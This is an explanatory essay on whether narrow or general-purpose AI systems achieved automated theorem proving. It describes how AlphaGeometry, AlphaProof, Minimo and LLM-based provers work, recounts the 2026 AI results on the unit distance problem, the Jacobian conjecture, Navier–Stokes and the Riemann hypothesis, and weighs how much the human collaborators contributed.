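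When AlphaGeometry faces a new problem, its deduction engine first derives all it can. If that doesn't reach the goal, the network adds a point to the figure and the engine runs again. The network was a small language model trained from scratch on only synthetic geometry, about 100 million examples, so AlphaGeometry was narrow. It solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the average gold medalist would have solved 25.9.

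In the 2024 comparison by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4, a general-purpose model of the time, suggested the extra points for the same kind of engine, and the combination solved only 15 problems. At this task, a small network with the right training was far more useful than a large model with broad knowledge.

But learning may not have been necessary. Sinha and colleagues combined Wu's method with simple deduction and solved 21 of the same problems without learning. Learning therefore helped AlphaGeometry solve four more problems than the best symbolic combination, or ten more than the GPT-4 version. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems AlphaGeometry missed, so running both solves 27, more than the average gold medalist. Siddharth Bhat, one of the researchers, compared Olympiad geometry to a chess endgame, "fixed with little wiggle room".

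AlphaGeometry succeeded partly because of its subject. Plane geometry has an engine that can derive hundreds of facts from a random figure, many of them interesting enough to train on. Random statements in number theory are mostly false or trivial, and no comparable engine can turn them into good problems. AlphaGeometry also uses only part of AlphaZero's method. Like AlphaZero, it has a network that makes suggestions and an exact program that follows them up, but its network learned from ready-made examples rather than from its own successes and failures.

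The 30 problems also made the system look stronger than it was, because they left out geometry problems that its formal language could not easily express. The original system solved 54% of all the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, solved 84%, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). The newer system's network was based on Gemini's design but was again trained from scratch on synthetic geometry data.

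### How AlphaProof trained

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, resembles AlphaZero much more closely. Its neural network has 3 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Given the current state of a proof, the network proposes several tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and discards any that fail.

Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random settings, AlphaProof started with a good deal of human knowledge, mostly about mathematics and programming. Hubert and colleagues first trained the network to predict the next fragment of text in about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of words) of code and mathematical writing, which included no Lean code. They then trained it to imitate some 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib.

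Gemini turned about a million problems in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof to practice on, often producing several versions of the same problem. Many of the translations were wrong. On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, the final translator was correct only 60% of the time on a single attempt. But AlphaProof could still practice on a wrong translation, because it was a precise statement. In each attempt, AlphaProof tried at random either to prove or to disprove the statement, so even false statements were useful.

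A program called the matchmaker did the job that the opponent does in self-play. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives the weights it used to choose problems:

- A problem that was new, or that AlphaProof sometimes solved and sometimes failed, had a weight of 1.
- A problem that had resisted repeated attempts had a weight of 0.1.
- A problem that AlphaProof had proved many times in a row had a weight of 0.001.
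- A statement that it had disproved had a weight of 0, and never came back.

The prover therefore spent most of its time on problems it could only just solve or not yet solve. It got 250 simulations for its first attempt at a problem and more after each failure, up to 16,000. The steps of each proof it found became training data, and the improved network then found proofs it could not find before. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the problems took another 100,000. By comparison, AlphaZero's chess games used 5,000 chips for nine hours, or about 1,900 TPU-days on a much older type of chip.

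### How AlphaProof searches

The search uses nearly the same scoring rule as AlphaZero, but here a step has a higher value when less work remains after it. If the network's predicted number of remaining steps is k, the value is 0.99 to the power k − 1, which is about 0.91 for ten steps and 0.61 for fifty.

The network can't list every possible step, so it generates six tactics when the search first reaches a state and adds more if the search keeps returning there. With the published settings, it adds the second batch after roughly 2,150 visits and the third after about 6,800. The search can therefore concentrate on a few options without permanently ruling out the rest.

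Proofs also branch in a way that games do not. A proof by induction, for example, must establish both a first case and a general step. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, AlphaProof's search gives priority to the one that looks hardest. AlphaProof measures the length of a proof by its longest branch rather than its total number of steps. Splitting 12 steps into two branches of six gives a length of 6, while splitting them into branches of one and eleven gives a length of 11. This rewards the prover for dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

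### Practicing on variants of a problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after it receives the problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem in Lean, including special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. For a problem about all functions with some property, one variant might assume the function is linear. AlphaProof then trains by reinforcement learning on the variants and the original together until it solves the original or runs out of time.

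Hubert and colleagues tested the system on a corrected version of miniF2F (mostly high-school contest problems), on 258 past Olympiad problems outside geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. The results depended heavily on the computing budget:

| Average budget per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
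| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Raising the search budget from two minutes to twelve hours, a factor of 360, added about ten percentage points on the Olympiad problems. This is expected if each further step of search multiplies the work. Improving the network that guides the search helped more. The fully trained network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

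The scores also varied by subject. With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Gemini's translations were also weaker in combinatorics, succeeding 33.3% of the time compared with 81.3% in algebra. AlphaProof may have been weak at combinatorics partly because it had fewer good problems to practice on, though the subject may also be harder to handle in Lean.

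### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together achieved a silver-medal score. People translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems, so their combined score was 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

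Contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, whereas AlphaProof spent two to three days on each problem it solved. It also needed help with questions that ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all numbers with this property". Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each of these questions, and AlphaProof tried to refute them. It refuted 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem, each within ten minutes, but only 7% for the hardest problem.

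AlphaProof's network wrote every proof step and could do nothing except write Lean tactics. But Gemini, a general-purpose model, translated the practice problems, guessed the answers and wrote the variants. People could have done the translation with enough time. The variants are a stronger reason to doubt that the result was narrow, because they included lemmas and ways of breaking up the problem, which are close to mathematical ideas. AlphaProof trained on variants before finding each of its three Olympiad solutions.

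The scores for search alone are better evidence for a narrow system, because Gemini had supplied only practice problems. AlphaProof still solved 43.7% of past Olympiad problems outside geometry, while earlier provers could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest ones. AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning therefore work for proofs, at least for contest problems, which draw on a fixed stock of concepts. Hubert and colleagues accept that research also requires new concepts, and their method has no way to add any.

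### Learning from axioms alone

A system closer to AlphaZero would invent its own problems and need no human mathematics beyond the axioms. Two earlier systems, rlCoP and TacticZero, learned to prove theorems by reinforcement learning without human proofs, but people still chose the theorems. Poesia and colleagues went further with Minimo, which starts with a randomly initialized network and the axioms of one subject: propositional logic, arithmetic or the theory of groups (a basic structure in algebra).

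Minimo alternates between proposing statements and trying to prove them. Its network starts out random and would normally write gibberish, so the system lets it choose only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. The first conjectures are grammatical but mostly worthless. In each round the network proposes 200, a tree search tries to prove them, and the network learns from the proofs. The system labels a statement "hard" if its proof is among the tenth that the network rated least likely. The network learns from these labels too, and the system then prompts it for more hard statements. This replaces the improving opponent that self-play provides in chess and Go.

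At first the search proves only 10% to 20% of the conjectures, which leaves few rewards to learn from. Minimo makes up for this by also training on what the failed searches proved by accident. Suppose the network conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0. The search can't prove it, but may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo then trains on that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. One round of failed searches can yield hundreds of true statements. When Poesia and colleagues turned this feature off, the network drifted toward proposing only easy statements.

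After five rounds, Minimo had clearly improved, though from a very low level. Its longest proofs grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. It also got better at proving theorems it had never seen, which people had chosen from a logic textbook and a game that teaches Lean. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all whole numbers n and m, which takes induction on the right variable.

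More rounds would probably not have turned Minimo into a mathematician. It can't save a theorem and use it later, so every proof starts from the axioms and can be exponentially longer than one that uses lemmas. It also made its conjectures harder mainly by making them longer. In group theory, where e is the element that plays the role of 1, the statement with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e(g⁻¹)²)). A beginner would find this hard to untangle, but it is mathematically uninteresting. Minimo found nothing comparable to the primes or Goldbach's conjecture, which Lenat's 1970s program AM had reached, though AM had a great deal of built-in help and Minimo had almost none.

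The experiment was too small to show that axioms are insufficient, but it does show that the missing piece is a sense of which problems are interesting. AlphaZero doesn't need this, because its only goal is to win and its opponent supplies the difficulty. A prover that sets its own problems can always find harder ones that lead to no useful results. Poesia and colleagues suggest that a system that could build its own library and pick out the useful results in it might be limited only by computing power. AlphaProof avoided the problem by practicing on a million questions that people had already thought worth asking.

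### Provers built on language models

Since AlphaProof, the strongest formal provers have mostly moved away from AlphaZero's design. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) distinguishes provers that consult Lean after every step from provers that write a whole proof as text and have Lean check it at the end. The second kind needs no special search, so a developer can build one by further training an existing language model on proofs.

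Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover, both from 2025, are built on large language models and write proofs as text. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 88.1% of the miniF2F test problems with up to 32 attempts at each. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which relies heavily on Lean's error messages to repair its proofs, solved 99.6%. Harmonic's Aristotle, also from 2025, adds a tree search to the language model. It drafts an argument in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas and searches for proofs of them in Lean. All three systems specialize in proofs, but they depend on much broader language ability than AlphaZero or AlphaGeometry had.

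Progress on the Putnam problems was even faster. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, both from early 2025, solved 1.6% and 5.3% of the 189 Putnam problems used to test AlphaProof, which solved 56.1%. By August and September 2026, several provers had reportedly solved all 672 problems in the full collection, according to a leaderboard cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026). At least one of them used DeepSeek V4, a general-purpose model. General-purpose models had already reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with proofs in ordinary prose rather than Lean, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

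Some evidence suggests that a general-purpose model can add something a specialized prover lacks. BFS-Prover-V2 uses Lean at every step, and its larger version, a specialized form of the language model Qwen2.5, solved 86.1% of the miniF2F problems. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner raised that to 95.1%, eliminating nearly two-thirds of the failures. But Gemini may have helped because it was a bigger and more capable model, not because it had knowledge outside mathematics.

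NanoProof tests what the older approach can do. Kripner and Straka built a small prover modelled on AlphaProof and trained it from scratch, first on general mathematical text, then on human Lean proofs, and finally on proofs it had found itself. It solved 50.8% of the miniF2F problems with 16 attempts at each, far fewer than Seed-Prover, but it used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. It also beat HyperTree Proof Search, a 2022 system of the same type, with about a ninetieth of the computing power.

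Comparisons with the stronger provers are hard to interpret. Kripner and Straka point out that the computing budgets reported for provers such as BFS-Prover-V2 leave out the enormous amount of computing used to train the underlying language model. Outsiders also can't check whether that model saw the test problems during training. The popularity of language models doesn't show that they are the better approach, because a developer can apply one to proofs almost immediately, while a prover like AlphaProof needs special data and software before it can run. Kripner and Straka call it an open question whether a small, narrow prover with a good search could match a large language model on an equal computing budget.

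## What overtook human mathematicians, and was it a narrow system?

Between May and November 2026, general-purpose language models went from solving their first well-known open problem to proving the Riemann hypothesis. No narrow system made comparable progress, but nobody had built one on the same scale, so these results don't show whether a narrow system would have failed.

### Gold medals in 2025

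In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, and wrote their proofs within the contestants' time limit, whereas AlphaProof had taken days the year before. Olympiad graders marked DeepMind's solutions, while three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, later told the research group Epoch AI that basically every leading model had won gold on the latest Olympiad.

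At this level, a general-purpose model had no clear advantage. Harmonic's specialized prover Aristotle also solved five of the six problems, with proofs in Lean. But the best-known results on open problems all came from general-purpose models.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

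A shrunken grid does better. On a grid of whole-number points, the point (0, 0) is at distance √65 from (1, 8), (4, 7) and 14 other points, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². If we shrink the grid until the distance √65 becomes 1, every point far from the edge has 16 partners at distance 1, which gives about 8n pairs.

To find distances that occur in many directions, one can use the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors there:

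- 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)
- 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying one factor from each line gives a point at distance √65 from zero. For instance, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32 directions.

But each doubling needs a new, larger prime, and the product of the primes has to stay small enough for the distance to fit inside the grid. With the best choice of primes, the number of pairs is n to the power 1 + C/log log n, for some constant C, and this exponent falls toward 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and raised the prize to $500 around 1995, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

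In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, called algebraic number fields, in which a single prime can split into many pairs of factors. If a prime splits into k pairs, choosing one factor from each pair gives 2ᵏ options, compared with two in the Gaussian integers. The construction can therefore get its doublings from the same few small primes, without ever moving on to larger ones. (Numbers in these systems correspond to points in many dimensions, and the construction projects them onto the plane in a way that keeps the chosen distances equal to 1.)

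Larger systems also need more points. But if the number of points, n, grows like Aᵏ and the number of partners per point grows like Bᵏ, for fixed A and B above 1, then the number of partners per point grows like n to the fixed power log B / log A, which Erdős thought impossible. The hard part is showing that suitable number systems exist for larger and larger k. The proof does this with infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which number theorists have known since the 1960s but had not expected to matter for distances in the plane.

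Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that the number of pairs reaches at least n to the power 1.014 for infinitely many n. The guaranteed number of partners grows very slowly, doubling only when the number of points increases by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹, but that is enough to refute the conjecture. The true growth rate remains unknown, since the best upper limit, from 1984, is about n to the power 4/3.

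People chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI was using to test the model. The model came up with the idea for the proof, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. This makes the model a clear case of an automatic mathematician that is not narrow.

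Mathematicians differed over how original the proof was. The number theorist Arul Shankar said it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. A column for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) attributed the success to persistence with known approaches and a willingness to suppose that Erdős was wrong. Both descriptions can be true, because the proof used only known tools but connected them in a new way. Mathematicians also found the connection useful, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), related techniques solved other important problems within days.

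### The Jacobian conjecture and the summer's other results

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move points around using polynomials. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks tiny regions, and for the first map it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original one.

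According to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions on July 19 and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. Checking a counterexample like this takes only algebra. One multiplies out the determinant to see that it is constant, then finds two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. The check doesn't depend on how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, and no public record of their exchanges shows how they did.

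On August 1, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems by an early version of Astra, its next major model. Gowers (2026) singles out two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, a group that finite structures cannot approximate in a certain sense. The other concerned networks in which a link joins every pair of points and each link has one of k colors. With two colors, six points are enough to force a triangle of a single color, and with three colors, 17 are needed. Astra proved that the number of points needed grows faster than any exponential in k, which Gowers had not necessarily expected anyone to prove in his lifetime.

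The cost was small, although reports of it differ. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the total number of tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to mean $2,000 for each problem, and noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had paid to attempt without success. People then worked with Astra to turn the arguments into papers, and Astra translated them into Lean.

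September's result, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, was much more expensive. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) links to an earlier report in the same newsletter that put OpenAI's spending in the millions. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November.

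OpenAI took 17 hours to verify its 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in Lean. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) compares this with human work, using an old rule of thumb that a person needs forty hours to formalize a page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the paper would need 132,800 hours of human work. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours may have involved a great deal of parallel computing. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, in a paper that Torres summarizes, found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so the Lean check supported the theorem but did not show that the written argument was sound.

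### Hundreds of results in October

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation. Suppose we want to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method exists unless P equals NP. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and it has similar consequences for many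 other problems. The release included a Lean version of the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost every result, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. They also report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so about 9% of attempts led to a result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000, which is still far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

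Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the models found the proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the next day. The theorem implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to turn through every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

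### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a formula based on the logarithm predicts this number very closely. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error in counting primes up to x can never be much larger than √x, which is a million when x is a trillion. One of the October papers had already proved a weaker limit of roughly x to the power 7/8. When x is a trillion, that allows an error of about 30 billion, nearly as large as the number of primes, though the limit becomes informative for much larger x.

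Alpöge announced the full proof on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how he and Claude found it. They started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the hypothesis, which involves counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. The method constructs a polynomial that is zero m times over at every solution, in the way that (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most D/m solutions.

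This trick has no obvious counterpart for the primes, because counting repeated zeros depends on differentiation and nobody knows how to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two approaches that appeared together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. The proof imitates repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge says this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians. He also writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

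Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the proof took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. The checking is much better documented. The Lean code consists of 175,187 files, and Sutherland compiled all of them without error on the day of the announcement. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of other people did the same. Two of the programs that accepted the proof have been formally proved never to accept a false one, provided that the usual axioms of set theory are sound. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet had to be retracted, although several without one had failed.

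On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof that Alessandro Masullo had been working on without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil wrote that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

### How much the human collaborators mattered

The human contribution ranged from choosing a problem to guiding the argument. For the unit distance problem and almost all of the October results, the model produced the proof after people gave it the question. By his own account, Alpöge did much more for the Riemann hypothesis, finding the starting point and steering Claude toward it. His account is the only direct evidence. As an Anthropic employee, he had a reason to credit Claude generously, but he claims the opening idea for himself.

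OpenAI's work also contributed. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6 with one of OpenAI's results, about a determinant related to Stepanov's method, and ends with the proof on November 16. If his opening idea came from that paper, then part of the apparent human guidance was a person noticing that one model's result could help another model. That is a real contribution, but a model with access to the same papers might also make it.

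Announced successes are a poor measure of what models can do by themselves, partly because companies rarely publish the prompts, which may contain important hints. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem, with no human guidance. Every solution had to be in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

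Bloom had picked the 68 problems for their interest and difficulty, and no person had solved any of them, so two solutions is a better result than it sounds next to the headlines. Models do much better on ordinary research questions. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June 2026 the best model answered six or seven of the ten questions in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics.

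These tests show that models can do research mathematics without help, so human guidance can't explain all of the 2026 results. It is unknown whether that guidance was essential for the Riemann hypothesis. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same published papers and the same computing budget, without Alpöge's guidance.

### The count of famous problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoids the problem of unreported failures by starting from a ranking of open problems. The ranking depends on how often papers mention each problem. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI as well as those that AI solved alone.

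A ranking by mentions measures how much attention a problem gets, and a famous problem isn't always harder than an obscure one. Still, mathematicians had thought about most of these problems for decades, and the rate at which they were solved suddenly rose from less than one a year to more than 60. That increase would be hard to explain without the new models.

Models do not seem to succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, though that explanation is popular and seemed plausible in August. Gowers noted that almost all of the most famous problems models had solved, including the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, had been settled by counterexamples. A model can keep trying one construction after another, and a good counterexample may be easy to check. But among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of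 human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in the October release, 78 out of 372.

Gowers also warned that it can be hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this refutes the statement that there are arbitrarily large odd numbers that are not such sums, but nobody would call the theorem a counterexample. Sorting the results differently could therefore change the shares somewhat, though they would have to change a lot for the explanation to hold.

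### What went into these systems

No narrow system produced any of these results. Claude and Astra write emails and software as well as proofs, and OpenAI described its unit distance model as general-purpose. OpenAI did not release the model behind the October results, so outsiders know less about it. The companies have not published full details of how they built any of these models, but they and their competitors have described the main methods behind earlier ones.

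The first ingredient is the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token of a text into a list of numbers. At every layer, it updates each list with a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, and it computes the weights from the tokens. In a proof that begins "let p be a prime", a later p can draw on the word "prime" even if pages of text lie between them. The transformer is a clear architectural insight, but it isn't specific to mathematics, and the same design works for images and proteins.

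The next step is pretraining on general text, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token and adjusts its settings to give the actual one a higher probability. Following a proof helps it predict the next line well. Pretraining is another architectural insight, but most of what the network gains from it is inherited human knowledge, and it gains so much only because of scale. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick in the October proofs of two almost unrelated problems. Those proofs also drew on papers by Sauer, Sabine Braun and Hannah Alpert. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing a human game, every model that has discovered these theorems was trained on human mathematics.

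Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then makes successful reasoning more likely. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program marks them. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average score is then 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens of correct attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. This method is an architectural insight and closely resembles AlphaZero's training, though people usually write the problems or the examples they are based on.

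The models also reason at great length before they answer. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result took 1 to 20 million tokens, or about 750,000 to 15 million words. Using a network's own writing as its working memory was an insight, but most of the benefit comes from scale, because a model can write for longer than any person can concentrate.

Running many agents at once is almost entirely a matter of scale. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. OpenAI had previously used swarms of 10,000 agents, according to Leech and colleagues, but the budget for the average October result was far too small for that, so running many agents is useful but not necessary.

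The last ingredient is the proof assistant Lean, a product of human logic and software engineering. Its library, mathlib, contains mathematical knowledge inherited from people and written in formal form. Lean can reliably grade proofs during training and pick out the one correct proof from a hundred attempts. It was not essential to every discovery, since people checked the unit distance proof by reading it. But no one could have read the whole argument for the Riemann hypothesis, so that claim would have been nearly worthless without Lean.

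### Do the results confirm that a few insights were enough?

The list contains only three or four architectural insights, depending on whether we count long reasoning, and none of them is about mathematics. Nobody had to write down how mathematicians think, as Gowers had tried to do, or find a new method for each branch, as Wu had done for geometry. The same model proved theorems in number theory, geometry and computer science. Anthropic and OpenAI succeeded separately, which suggests that the result didn't depend on one company's secret. Somebody who predicted that a few general ideas about learning would be enough, without a breakthrough in understanding mathematical thought, can fairly claim to have been right about that.

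But the insights were not enough by themselves. The transformer dates from 2017 and reinforcement learning is decades older, yet for years language models with the same basic design struggled with school arithmetic. By 2026, developers had added enormous amounts of computing power, text and practice problems, along with many smaller improvements to training that the companies have not published. The number of insights depends partly on how many of these improvements count as insights. The models also started from almost everything people have written about mathematics, and using a few insights to get from there to new theorems is a smaller feat than creating the mathematics from axioms.

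The prediction about a narrow system is harder to judge. The unit distance proof connected two distant areas of mathematics, number theory and geometry, and Sauer's trick and the Riemann proof also show the value of knowing a great deal of mathematics. But these results give no sign that the models needed to know anything outside mathematics. General text may still have helped in less visible ways, for example by teaching the models to plan, to notice mistakes or to read the English in which mathematicians explain their ideas.

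Companies also have a commercial reason to build general-purpose models. The same model can serve programmers, students and lawyers, while one that only proves theorems would have few customers. Narrow systems may therefore be missing from the list of successes more because there is little market for them than because mathematics requires a general system.

### The missing experiment

The obvious test is to train two models of the same design with the same computing budget, one on general text and the other only on mathematics. Both would then get the same reinforcement learning on mathematical problems and attempt a fixed list of open problems without human help, as in FrontierMath Erdős. Nobody has published such a comparison with models strong enough to solve any of the problems. The small provers that researchers have trained from scratch are far too weak to answer the question.

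One difficulty is that mathematicians haven't written enough to match the training data of a general model. Half a million research papers of 20,000 tokens each contain about ten billion tokens, while developers train large language models on more than ten trillion. If the mathematical model did worse than the general model, the cause might be the amount of text rather than the subject. A third model, trained on ten billion tokens of mixed text, would help separate the two explanations. If it did worse than the mathematical model, mathematics would be the better training data at that size, and the general model's advantage would probably come from being trained on more text.

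Developers could also make up the shortage with machine-generated mathematics, but if a general-purpose model wrote the practice material, as Gemini did for AlphaProof, its broader knowledge could shape the supposedly narrow system. The mathematical model could avoid this by generating its own problems and checking its proofs in Lean, but it would then face the same difficulty as Minimo in telling interesting statements from merely complicated ones.

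It would be easier to take a model like Claude and remove every ability except mathematics. If the resulting model could still prove major theorems, that would show that a machine can do mathematics at this level without being able to do much else, but not that anyone could have built it without first building a general one.

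## Are the machines better at all of mathematics or only at proving?

By most measures, AI systems now outperform human mathematicians at proving, but the systems of 2026 mostly answered questions people had already asked, in terms people had already defined. The evidence on the rest of mathematics is thinner. It suggests that machines still lag at forming concepts and explaining new results, though they may soon catch up.

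### Proving

In six months, AI helped to settle nearly a third of the 100 most-discussed open problems. Models working alone still fail on most hard problems, but so do people. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects us to look back on that proof as the moment we realized AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, was more skeptical a few weeks before that proof appeared. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he called the complete automation of proving "a prospect still far from today's reality". That judgment has held up poorly, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks that mathematicians use proof to validate discoveries, and that the creative part of the subject lies elsewhere.

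### Thurston's account of progress

The geometer and Fields medalist William Thurston held a similar view long before machines could prove anything difficult. In 2010 an undergraduate asked on MathOverflow what an ordinary person could contribute to mathematics. Thurston replied: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis quotes the exchange at length in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Thurston doubted that even Fermat's Last Theorem matters much as a statement, and valued it because the attempt to prove it led mathematicians to ideas that improved their understanding. He measured progress by changes in how people think, so a correct proof that taught nobody anything would count for very little.

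David Bessis, who left research mathematics to found a machine-learning company, says that one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once the groundwork was in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true, then finding definitions that made it easy to state. In his view, mathematicians rewarded theorems because they were a good proxy for this kind of work. A famous conjecture was so hard for people that anyone who proved it had almost certainly found a new concept on the way. If a machine can prove the conjecture without finding a new concept, a proof is no longer good evidence that one was found.

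Klainerman's favorite illustration is the history of polynomial equations. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then studied the symmetries among an equation's solutions to explain which equations such formulas can solve. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra.

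### Choosing problems

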